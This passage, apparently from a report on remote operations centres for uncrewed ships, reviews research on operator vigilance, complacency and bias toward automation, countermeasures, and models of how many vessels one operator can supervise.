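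A meta-analysis by See and colleagues in 1995 found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, the mean effect size was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. These effect sizes are scaled by the residual error in the time-on-task analysis rather than by the spread between people, so they are not ordinary standardised differences. The effect of event rate on the predicted loss depended on the combination of other task features. When people had to remember a physical standard such as brightness, the loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rate to about 1.0 at the fastest. When they compared symbols that were all in view, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. In the two remaining combinations, it shrank slightly as events sped up.

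In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged findings that sensitivity falls during a watch. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people rarely give false alarms, even at the start. If people later adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, their false-alarm rate cannot drop further, so only their hit rate falls, which looks like lost sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* treats this floor effect as a major limitation of current vigilance research.

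To test their argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to watch for words that named four-legged animals. For some participants, the other words included a few lures, animals without four legs, which prompted false alarms. An analysis of all responses showed a loss of sensitivity. When the researchers compared only the targets with the lures, the loss disappeared but the stricter criterion remained. Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the earlier evidence.

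In 2021, McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals, because someone who is attending should rarely miss a strong one. As the watch went on, they found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond at all. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Both results make lapses a concern for a remote operations centre. The stricter criterion has the most consistent support, while the size of any true loss of sensitivity remains uncertain.

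### Rival explanations

These measurements describe how detection fails, but not why. Four explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Monitoring uses up a limited mental capacity | Harder tasks cause a steeper decline, and recovery requires rest |
| Mind-wandering or understimulation | The task is too dull to hold attention | A more varied or demanding task causes a smaller decline |
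| Failing control of attention | Capacity remains, but the person gradually loses the ability to keep it on the task | A brief interruption that renews the goal restores detection without rest |
| Opportunity cost | Other activities come to seem more worthwhile | Rewards reduce the decline and attractive alternatives increase it, at the same difficulty |

The evidence that detection falls because monitoring depletes a limited capacity is mixed. Monitoring is harder work than it looks, which supports this explanation. People rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. In a three-hour experiment by Frankenhaeuser and colleagues, stress hormones rose during a supposedly understimulating monitoring task as well as during a busy one with buttons, levers and pedals. See and colleagues also found larger losses of sensitivity in more demanding tasks. But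 a telephone message restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, which should not have happened if they had used up a limited capacity.

Understimulation explains why a busier task sometimes helps. Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although the participants still missed many signals. Yet when Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demands helped only up to a rather low level, after which the decline returned.

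The effects of interruptions fit the idea of failing control. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Thirty seconds seems too short to replenish mental resources much. But an interruption is also a change of activity, so the result fits understimulation nearly as well.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues set out the opportunity-cost account in 2013. It is consistent with an argument in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal because of motivation and effort, not tired senses. Mackworth's danger zone is hard to reconcile with the opportunity-cost account, since the warning should have made detection seem more valuable, but he offered no reward for detecting signals.

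In the pupil experiment, the pupil's response to each event tracked the decline in performance, but its resting size did not. This is some evidence against simple sleepiness, which should also change the resting size. However, neither measure predicted how fast a person would respond on a given occasion. Klein and Feltmate do not expect any single explanation to account for the decline on its own, and think several causes often operate together. Designers should therefore prefer remedies that several explanations support.

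### Watchkeepers at sea

Accident investigators have seen similar behaviour on ships. In the *Annual Report 2024* (2025) of the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, Chief Inspector Andrew Moll saw no sign that significant collisions and groundings of merchant ships were becoming less common. "Humans do not make good monitors," he wrote, adding that under-stimulated people will find other things to do. He called for a radical rethink of the human watchkeeper's role.

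Moll cited four collisions. He attributed the fatal collision between Scot Carrier and Karin Høj to poor watchkeeping. Two others were still under investigation. In one of these, in March 2025, the cargo ship Solong struck the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate. The BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash* reports an interim finding that the ships had no dedicated lookouts.

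These remarks are an experienced investigator's judgement and don't measure how detection changes during a watch. They fit understimulation and opportunity cost better than depletion, but tiredness may matter too. In a safety notice published the same month, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025) insisted that a watchkeeper be well rested as well as present on the bridge.

Moll also cited a study of electronic charts by his branch and its Danish counterpart, which indicated that watchkeepers can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to danger. If operators in a ROC leave such alerts switched off, the alerts cannot compensate for the fall in detection during a long watch.

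### When targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

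Baddeley and Colquhoun found a related pattern in 1969. Their participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds and looked for rows in which one disc was slightly larger. These rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. Hits and false alarms both rose as targets became more common, as expected when people use a looser criterion for reporting a target. As the session went on, the criterion became stricter, especially when targets were rare, while sensitivity stayed the same.

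Expectation may explain part of the vigilance decrement. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and found support for the idea that people begin by overestimating how often signals will appear. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer signals and detect fewer of the real ones.

This adjustment can be quite rational. If p is the share of events that are signals, the criterion that produces the fewest errors overall is:

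c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

When half of the events are signals, the operator with a sensitivity of 2.56 makes the fewest errors with a criterion of 0, and she detects 90% of the signals. When one event in a hundred is a signal, her best criterion rises to 1.79, and she detects only about 30%. Signals are then so rare that the stricter criterion prevents more false alarms than it adds misses.

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful, which is wrong for a ship. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion when events occur in 1% of checks returns to 0. Managers can encourage operators to lower their criterion by making doubtful reports easy, for example with a button that asks a colleague to take a second look. If they criticise every unnecessary slowdown, operators will tend to raise it. Serious events in a ROC should be much rarer than one in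 a hundred checks, so the experiments may understate the problem.

### Remedies and their costs

Watches would have to be very short to prevent most of the decline in detection, because it happens early. Cutting a four-hour watch to two hours would leave most of it in place. In a study by Johnson and McMenemy, soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty took longer to detect targets as time went on, and the researchers recommended a limit of one hour or less. The targets popped up in a realistic scene, which is closer to a lookout's job than watching a clock is, but still very different from supervising several ships from a desk.

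Half an hour on watch and half an hour off would require two operators per desk and 23 changes of operator in a 12-hour shift. Each incoming operator would need to learn the state of every ship. Bainbridge described plant operators who took 15 to 30 minutes to do the same for their plant, so a half-hour watch could end just as the operator had caught up. Unless the changes are very well organised, watches of about an hour seem a better compromise for quiet periods.

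Breaks have the best experimental support. Mackworth's half-hour break restored detection completely, and Jenkins's half-minute interruptions prevented much of the decline. In a 1958 experiment by McCormack, responses slowed over 40 to 50 minutes, and a longer interruption restored their speed more than a shorter one. These results share no common effect size, so a manager cannot use them to compare one long break with many short ones. A long break requires somebody to cover the desk. A half-minute break takes little staff time, but a colleague or an alert still has to cover the ships, and the break must not interrupt an operator who is following a developing situation.

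Rotation moves the operator to different work instead of rest. If monitoring depletes a general capacity, switching screens should help little, but if boredom is the problem, it may help. Warm and colleagues had people alternate one-hour vigilance tasks with data entry for three consecutive 12-hour days. The participants became more drowsy, strained and fatigued, especially when the data entry was heavier. The study does not show that they would have done better without rotation, but it gives no reason to treat office work as recovery. An operator who moves to another group of ships also has to learn a new situation, just as she would at a change of watch.

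The system could make signals less rare by occasionally inserting a false echo or a fake abnormal reading, then telling the operator whether she caught it. In laboratory studies, more frequent signals and feedback both improve detection. But some of the improvement may come from operators becoming more willing to report a signal, so a remote operations centre should expect more false reports. An operator might also slow a real ship for a boat that doesn't exist, or dismiss a real boat as another test. The system would have to label each artificial signal as soon as she responded, remove all of them when a real problem arose, and never send one to the ship's own navigation system.

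Training is a safer way to apply the same idea. Colquhoun and Baddeley found that people who first practised with frequent signals did better later, even when signals were rare. A short simulator session before a watch could provide this practice without putting anything false on a live display. It would take staff time, and no one has established how long the benefit would last in a ROC.

A useful side task may keep an operator alert, but it can also take her attention away from the ships. Mackworth's participants detected less while they waited for a telephone call, and in the engine-room study, clicking through low-priority readings hid important changes. The best side tasks make the operator look at the ships, for example by comparing each one's progress with its voyage plan or predicting which vessels it will meet next. They should be easy to drop when something happens. Loeb's results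 suggest keeping the demands of even these tasks low, but a check that requires no thought would have the same weakness as the logbooks Bainbridge described.

Scheduling around the body clock matters most at night, because sleep loss impairs monitoring more then than by day, with the worst effects in the early morning. Partial sleep loss has moderate to large effects on reaction-time tests, even those lasting only three minutes. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100% to 70% as time without sleep increased from 6 to 66 hours, though 66 hours is far longer than any acceptable shift. Changing when people sleep is more relevant to a rota. Taub and Berger found that detection got worse when people slept for their usual eight hours but several hours earlier or later than normal.

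A ROC should therefore avoid abrupt changes between day and night shifts, and schedule its shortest watches for the early morning. Ships could make difficult port calls by day where tides and customers allow. A company with control rooms in distant time zones could have people supervise every ship during their own daytime, but it would need more staff, local knowledge in each room, and a reliable way to transfer control of a moving ship between rooms.

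## Why reliable automation gets less attention

Complacency means checking automation less often than its possible failures warrant. Even a well-rested operator at the start of her watch may hardly look at a ship that has never given her trouble. Unlike the vigilance decrement, which depends on how long someone has been watching, complacency depends on how the automation has behaved. A half-hour break can restore an operator's ability to detect problems after a long watch, but it won't change her opinion of a ship that has run for eight months without a fault.

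The effect of automation's reliability on detection is easy to confuse with the effect of time on task, because operators need time to learn that a system is reliable, and their detection may be falling during that time anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the time on task the same and change only the automation's reliability record.

### The 1993 experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main set-up, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. They worked for four 30-minute sessions.

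In the experiment, the automated routine's reliability was the share of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed at about 56% or about 88% throughout. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the routine's failures, compared with roughly four-fifths for those with changing reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or changing.

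Both groups had spent the same time at the task, so time alone cannot explain the gap. The lapse also occurred only when people had competing work, whereas the vigilance decrement appears in people who have nothing else to do. The decrement is therefore the main concern for an operator supervising a single quiet ship, but with one busy ship and two quiet ones, complacency about the quiet ones becomes the greater concern.

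The experiments compared steady reliability with changing reliability, which is not quite the same as comparing good automation with bad. Some participants in the constant condition had a routine that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Even the better routine missed one in eight, a rate no company would accept in software for an uncrewed ship.

### One failure in a nearly perfect system

*Near-Perfect Automation* comes closer to the conditions in a ROC. Its 73 participants monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two mistakes, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of the participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. A miss is harder to catch because, unlike a false alarm, it doesn't draw the operator's attention to the feed with the error.

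Every feed in that experiment was almost perfect, so the result cannot show that reliability caused the lapses. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) varied both the reliability of the systems and the complexity of the monitoring, while participants also flew a simulated aircraft by hand. Participants were worse at catching failures in the more reliable systems.

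*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found that more reliable automation did not get less attention. Ninety-six participants each supervised three automated displays, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays, and their detection of failures hardly differed between them. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and did worse when the workload was high. The researchers concluded that people who monitor several displays tend to trust the system as a whole.

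That could reconcile the findings. If people form one opinion of the whole system, a reliable display and an unreliable one on the same desk will get similar attention, even though a desk with only reliable displays would get less. An operator in a ROC may therefore watch a ship with a faulty radar no more closely than two ships without faults. Telling the operator about the fault at the start of the watch may not be enough, so the ship's display should keep showing it.

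### When rare checking is sensible

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to how researchers diagnosed complacency. An operator who divides her attention perfectly will still miss some failures, because they happen while she is looking elsewhere. If a system seldom fails, checking it rarely may be the best use of her time. Researchers therefore can't attribute a missed failure to complacency until they have worked out how often she should have checked the system.

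A simple model shows the force of this. Suppose an operator checks a ship every T minutes. Each check costs her k in effort, the ship fails λ times per minute on average, and each minute of unnoticed failure does harm D. A failure goes unnoticed for T ÷ 2 minutes on average, so:

cost per minute = k ÷ T + λDT ÷ 2

The cost is lowest when:

T = √(2k ÷ λD)

Suppose a ship fails once in 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, and one minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as making 120 checks. The best interval between checks is then √(2 × 6,000 ÷ 120), or 10 minutes. If the ship becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval grows to 100 minutes. An operator who follows that schedule will take 50 minutes on average to notice a failure, but she has done nothing wrong by this standard.

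The answer changes if the harm arrives all at once. Suppose a ship that loses steering will hit the rocks ten minutes later. Checking more often than every ten minutes gains nothing, and checking less often means catching some failures too late. The best interval is therefore ten minutes at any level of reliability, unless a check isn't worth the effort, in which case it is best not to check at all.

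Bagheri and Jamieson built a similar model for a flight simulation with one automated task, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They also found that the best sampling strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which supports the view that they were not simply making the best use of their attention. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people gain experience of a reliable system. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor performance.

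To settle the matter, a study would have to record which sources people check and when, vary the automation's reliability, and see whether people check less often than they should. The standard for how often they should check would depend on how long a failure stays visible, how serious it would be to miss, and what else needs attention. The 1993 experiments counted detected failures, which is not enough. The two more recent laboratory studies added eye tracking, which shows where people looked but does not by itself show where they should have looked. Bagheri and Jamieson supplied the standard, but they applied it to existing data.

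Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured complacency another way in 2008. Their participants ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to open particular readings to verify each diagnosis, so the researchers knew which checks were necessary. Participants skipped some of them. Skipped checks are stronger evidence of complacency than a missed failure, although skipping a check can be reasonable if the aid is nearly always right.

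Some studies have found that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, but the literature as a whole is inconsistent (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

Moray's objection matters to a ROC whichever side is right. If an operator checks too rarely by any reasonable standard, training or a better display might help. If she already checks at the best rate for her workload, urging her to try harder will only take attention from another ship. Managers should base the interval between checks on how soon a failure could do harm, so a ship near rocks needs frequent checks even if its automation has never failed.

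### Automation bias

Complacency affects how often people check automation, while automation bias affects what they do with its advice. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system did not flag a problem, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice.

For example, a ship's software might mistake a tug and the barge it is towing for two separate vessels and plan a course between them. An operator who approves the plan makes a commission error. If a small boat appears on camera but the software doesn't detect it, and the operator does nothing because there was no alert, she makes an omission error.

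*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, reports that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Adding a second person does not guarantee protection against bias either, since it affects teams too. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems, with attention central to both.

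More checking would not prevent every such error. In later experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin, some participants opened all the readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis without taking them in, and still accepted the diagnosis.

### The automation conundrum

In 2017, human factors researcher Mica Endsley called the broader problem the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, operators pay less attention to it and know less about its state, so they are less able to intervene when it fails. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos et al., 2025) applies this to safety-critical systems, including remotely supervised ships. Co-author Stig Ole Johnsen says in Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* that people have to step in just when they are least engaged.

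Better automation can still make a ship safer, even if the operator misses a larger share of its failures. Suppose a ship's software fails ten times a year and the operator misses 40% of the failures, which leaves four unnoticed. An improved version fails once a year, but she now misses 80% of failures, which leaves an average of 0.8 a year. Assuming that she still misses 40% would give 0.4, half the true number.

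### Degrees of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of a related trade-off. They studied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the automation does. Automation can act at four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when it takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

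| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at taking over after a breakdown. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. The evidence that people got worse at taking over is weaker than the evidence that routine performance improved. Its p-value was 0.03 in a one-sided test, or about 0.06 in a two-sided one. The results for workload and situation awareness were weaker still and varied a good deal between studies.

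The most striking result comes from six studies in which automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. This shift had a correlation of −0.90 with manual performance after a breakdown. However, only two of the six studies seem to have measured that outcome, and both came from members of the same research team, so the estimate is fragile. It is still plausible that people recover better when they have been choosing actions themselves.

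The effect may not carry over to professionals in complex workplaces either, since most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predictions with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator, which reproduces the whole control room, and did not find the trade-off. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, trace their growing doubts to a series of studies connected with the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. In a response to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning also argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one cannot predict performance in the other.

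In their reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the simulation, the measures and the results all limited what Jamieson and Skraaning could conclude. Jamieson and Skraaning answered these criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

Neither side's evidence closely matches conditions in a ROC. ROC operators are professionals, like the nuclear operators, but they may spend far more time passively monitoring. The meta-analysis also defined failure as a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand. A ship's software may fail less obviously, for instance by continuing to navigate with a wrong picture of the traffic. The trade-off is a good reason to test operators after long periods of automated sailing, but the figures cannot predict how badly the operators would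 do.

### Countermeasures

One option is for the automation to display its confidence. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter tested this with instructor pilots using an aid that advised them about ice on a simulated aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. In a 2013 study by Helldin and colleagues, drivers who saw how uncertain an automated car was took over faster when they needed to, but spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away may be a sensible way to use the display, but it makes the driver depend on the car to detect its own limits.

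On a ship that seldom fails, the confidence reading would almost always be high, and operators would soon stop looking at it. A drop in confidence should therefore change the display noticeably. This will not help when the software reports high confidence but is wrong, as it might be about the tug and barge.

Training can include failures, so that operators first experience one in a simulator instead of at sea. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses then checked more of the necessary readings, but not all of them, and the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis later. This is compatible with the 2010 review's conclusion about simple practice, since people who practice with working automation mostly learn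 to trust it.

ROC training should include failures that trigger no alert, because people miss these most. The failures also have to vary, or operators will learn to check only for the examples they have seen. It is unclear how long the benefit of this training lasts. Months of trouble-free sailing could undo it, so a single course at the start of the job is unlikely to be enough.

Periodic manual control has more direct support. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants took over the automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session and caught more automation failures after automation resumed. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which presents a computer model of the effect, treats this remedy as well established by experiments. It is a form of adaptive automation, in which tasks move between the person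 and the computer. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe adaptive automation as a proposed way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing its drawbacks.

Taking over a ship is riskier than taking over a set of simulated gauges. If software steers well and rarely fails, an hour of manual steering through a data link may add more risk than it removes. It would also leave the operator less attention for her other ships. Regular manual control makes most sense in open water, with a colleague watching the rest of the fleet. It would help preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. A simulator is a better place to practise steering in narrow channels. Operators could also take over only the monitoring and check a ship's engine readings themselves for ten minutes, which is closer to what participants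 did in the experiment.

The design could also require the operator to make some of the decisions. The meta-analysis gives this some support, because manual performance declined most when automation chose the action. But an approval button is a poor way to involve the operator, because she may approve the software's plan without examining it. Automation bias makes this more likely when the software is usually right. Johnsen and his colleagues warn that final approval gives operators only the appearance of control if they lack the information or opportunity to act.

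It would be better to ask the operator for her choice before she sees the software's. As a ship approaches a crossing, she could mark which vessel she thinks is the main hazard and which way she would turn, and the display could then show where the software's choices differ from hers. Nobody seems to have tested this in a ROC. The ship must also be able to carry on safely if she does not answer. If each of three ships reaches such a crossing every half hour and each decision takes two minutes, the operator will spend a fifth of her watch on these decisions.

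## How many vessels one operator can watch

Anything that keeps an operator involved with one ship takes time away from the others. The number of ships each operator can supervise largely determines whether remote operation saves money, because moving a crew ashore saves little if every ship still needs its own crew.

SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that coordinated the technical work for the SEAMLESS demonstration, describes Reach Remote 1 in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. Small uncrewed survey vessels like this one can replace large offshore ships, which cuts emissions by 90% and crew by 75%. A cargo ship cannot shrink in the same way because it has to carry the cargo, so Håvard Nordahl of SINTEF wants ships to become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. SINTEF also points to a shortage of seafarers, citing a 2021 industry estimate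 that shipping would lack about 89,000 officers by 2026.

Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, found similar reasoning among the 44 maritime professionals in their study of Nordic ferries and control rooms. One ROC operator's business plan depended largely on cutting onboard crew costs, which it put at 50–60% of operating costs on short routes. One operator envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six ships, or two to three ships per navigator. Kongsberg's *REACH REMOTE* describes a plan for one captain to control several survey vessels at once. None of these figures comes from a test of how many ships people can handle.

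### What several ships ask of attention

An operator watching several ships has to choose which ship to look at, then what to check on it. Each time she switches, she has to find the right displays, recall where the ship was going, and work out what has changed. She also has to remember what she left unfinished on the previous ship.

Suppose an operator supervising the vessels Marit and Therese slows Marit to let a ferry pass and plans to restore its speed in five minutes. Two minutes later, a camera fails on Therese, and the operator spends ten minutes dealing with it. Marit is still following her order, so no alert reminds her to speed it up. When she returns to Marit, she may still be allowing for the wind around Therese.

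Researchers call this last mistake the carryover effect, and the experts and experienced mariners in Man and Persson's study consistently named it as a risk. It is hard for an operator to catch because her mental picture is detailed and recent, even though it is of another ship.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, expected memory to limit how many robots a person could control. The operator has to remember each robot's state, what it can do, and which mode its controls are in. The effort of dealing with each robot increases with the number of robots.

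### How long the delays are

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured delays in a simulation of four military drones. The twelve participants were students and military personnel, nine of whom had flying experience. Each completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves, but participants had to reroute them and, in most versions of the task, order them to arm and fire.

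| Delay | Mean | Standard deviation | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s | Time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution |
| Queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s | Time a drone waited while the participant dealt with another |
| Unnoticed need | 263.7 s | 239.7 s | Time a drone needed attention while the participant was inactive |

The paper does not make clear whether the times in seconds are averages per event or totals per session, so the proportions are safer to use. Participants' failure to notice that a drone needed them, rather than being busy with another drone, accounted for 63% of all the delay in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

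Some of these delays came from unfinished tasks. A drone in a holding pattern stayed there until the participant ordered it to leave, and participants often forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling. Marit is in the same position, still slowed for a ferry that passed long ago.

The experiment gives only an upper limit for the time an operator needs to understand the new situation after a switch. That time is part of the interaction delay, so it averaged less than 81.5 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse movements when a participant started work on a drone, but not when the participant had understood its situation. Man and Persson's participants described switching between ships with different routes, traffic and battery states as demanding, but interviews can't show how long this understanding takes. A ROC will have to measure the time for its own operators,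 for example by asking them in a simulator to name a ship's main hazard as soon as they know it.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one operator can supervise, estimated from how long each can be left alone and how long each needs when attended. The time a vehicle can be left alone is its neglect time (N), and the time it needs from the operator is its interaction time (I). Each vehicle repeats a cycle of N + I minutes and needs the operator for I of them, so it takes up this share of her time:

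share of time per vehicle = I ÷ (N + I)

Dividing her whole time by that share gives the fan-out:

fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I = N ÷ I + 1

If a ship can run alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5. The operator spends 3 minutes on each of five ships in turn and gets back to the first one 12 minutes after leaving it. The "+ 1" is the ship she is working on while the other four run alone.

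This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Each ship in the example takes 20% of her time, so she could watch at most three and stay below that level.

The formula also assumes that she reaches every ship the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add the waiting time (W) to the interaction time:

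fan-out = N ÷ (I + W) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3. The formula counts the time a ship waits as time the operator spends working, although she may be idle. This makes the estimate more cautious, which is sensible for ships, but three ships would not fill her time. Waiting also depends on fleet size, so a waiting time measured with five ships will probably be too long for three.

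In the drone experiment, including waiting times reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant stopped them within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. In the simulations they reviewed, one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, which suggests that capacity depends heavily on the task.

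Neglect time depends partly on the operator's judgment. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper predicts that the error will grow as the gap between those two times widens. If an operator returns after 6 minutes to a ship that could run alone for 12, and each visit takes 3 minutes, her fan-out is 6 ÷ 3 + 1 = 3. If she believes the ship can run alone for 20 minutes, it may wait 8 minutes for her. Clear information about what each ship can handle could therefore increase capacity without any change to the ship.

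Slowing a ship down also increases its neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich make this point about robots, but add that it's a poor solution when the aim is to arrive quickly. They also describe measuring fan-out directly, by adding robots until the team's overall performance stops improving. Choosing a fleet's size this way would be dangerous, because the total cargo moved could still be rising while individual ships waited too long for help.

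### What the average hides

An operator whose ships need her 60% of the time on average will sometimes have nothing to do and sometimes have two ships in trouble. Suppose each ship needs help 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k out of n ships need help at a given moment is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With three ships, there is a 51.2% chance that none needs help, a 38.4% chance that exactly one does, and a 10.4% chance that two or more need it at once.

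| Ships | None needs help | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |

In a two-hour watch, two or more ships would need help at the same time for a total of about 12 minutes with three ships and 32 minutes with five. The real figures would be somewhat higher for an operator working alone, because a ship that has to wait needs help for longer.

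However, a single cause can put several ships in difficulty at once. Fog over the Oslofjord affects every ship there, a busy summer weekend brings small boats out everywhere, and a failed network can cut off the whole fleet. Ships that run the same software may also share its faults.

Suppose such a problem affects the whole fleet 10% of the time. Each ship needs help 80% of the time during the problem and about 13% of the time otherwise, so the average is still 20%.

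| Situation | Independent ships | Shared problems |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more of three ships need help | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| All three ships need help | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| Two or more of five ships need help | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| All five ships need help | 0.03% | 3.3% |

With five ships, the share of time when two or more need help falls, because more of the problems occur at the same time. But all five need help at once about a hundred times as often. An average workload, or even an average amount of overlap, could make a fleet look manageable when a foggy morning would overwhelm the operator. These percentages are invented, and a company would need its own timed records of ships' requests for help to see how often they coincide.

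Unlike fog, a shared link failure prevents the operator from helping any of the ships, however few she is watching, so each ship has to reach a fallback state by itself.

### Evidence from ships and offshore platforms

There is little evidence on vessels. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, knew of no published demonstration of one operator reliably supervising several vessels with acceptable performance in realistic conditions. They cite an experiment by Veitch and colleagues in which operators performed worse with three vessels than with one. The Horten trial uses three real ships, but the operator does an engineer's work and can talk to crews on board.

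Petroleum companies face a similar problem with unmanned offshore platforms. Hepsø (2018), in *MultiKon*, describes a project by the Norwegian oil company Statoil, now Equinor, to run several platforms from one control room ashore. The business case depended on how many platforms one location could control safely. The project's questions were whether operators might confuse platforms under time pressure, how they could move between tasks on different platforms, and how large a disturbance the control room should be able to handle.

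Hepsø's slides compare three display concepts. The first gives each platform its own displays, and the second combines all the platforms in a single set. The third divides the displays by function, with one zone for platforms in normal operation and another for those with a problem or with people on board. Some staff can then concentrate on a troubled platform while others watch the rest. The SEAMLESS partners chose much the same division of work for ships.

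According to the slides, similarity between platforms also matters for expanding the operation. Platforms can differ in their alarms, symbols, automation, equipment and oil reservoirs. Similar displays should make switching easier because the operator doesn't have to relearn where things are. But if two ships look almost identical on the screen, carryover errors are probably more likely. A reasonable solution is to use the same layout for every ship but give each one a distinctive name, desk position and colour band.

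In one variant in the slides, the operator watches all the platforms from a distance and walks to a separate desk to control one. The walk would make it harder to give a command to the wrong platform, but it could delay help to a ship that needs it urgently.

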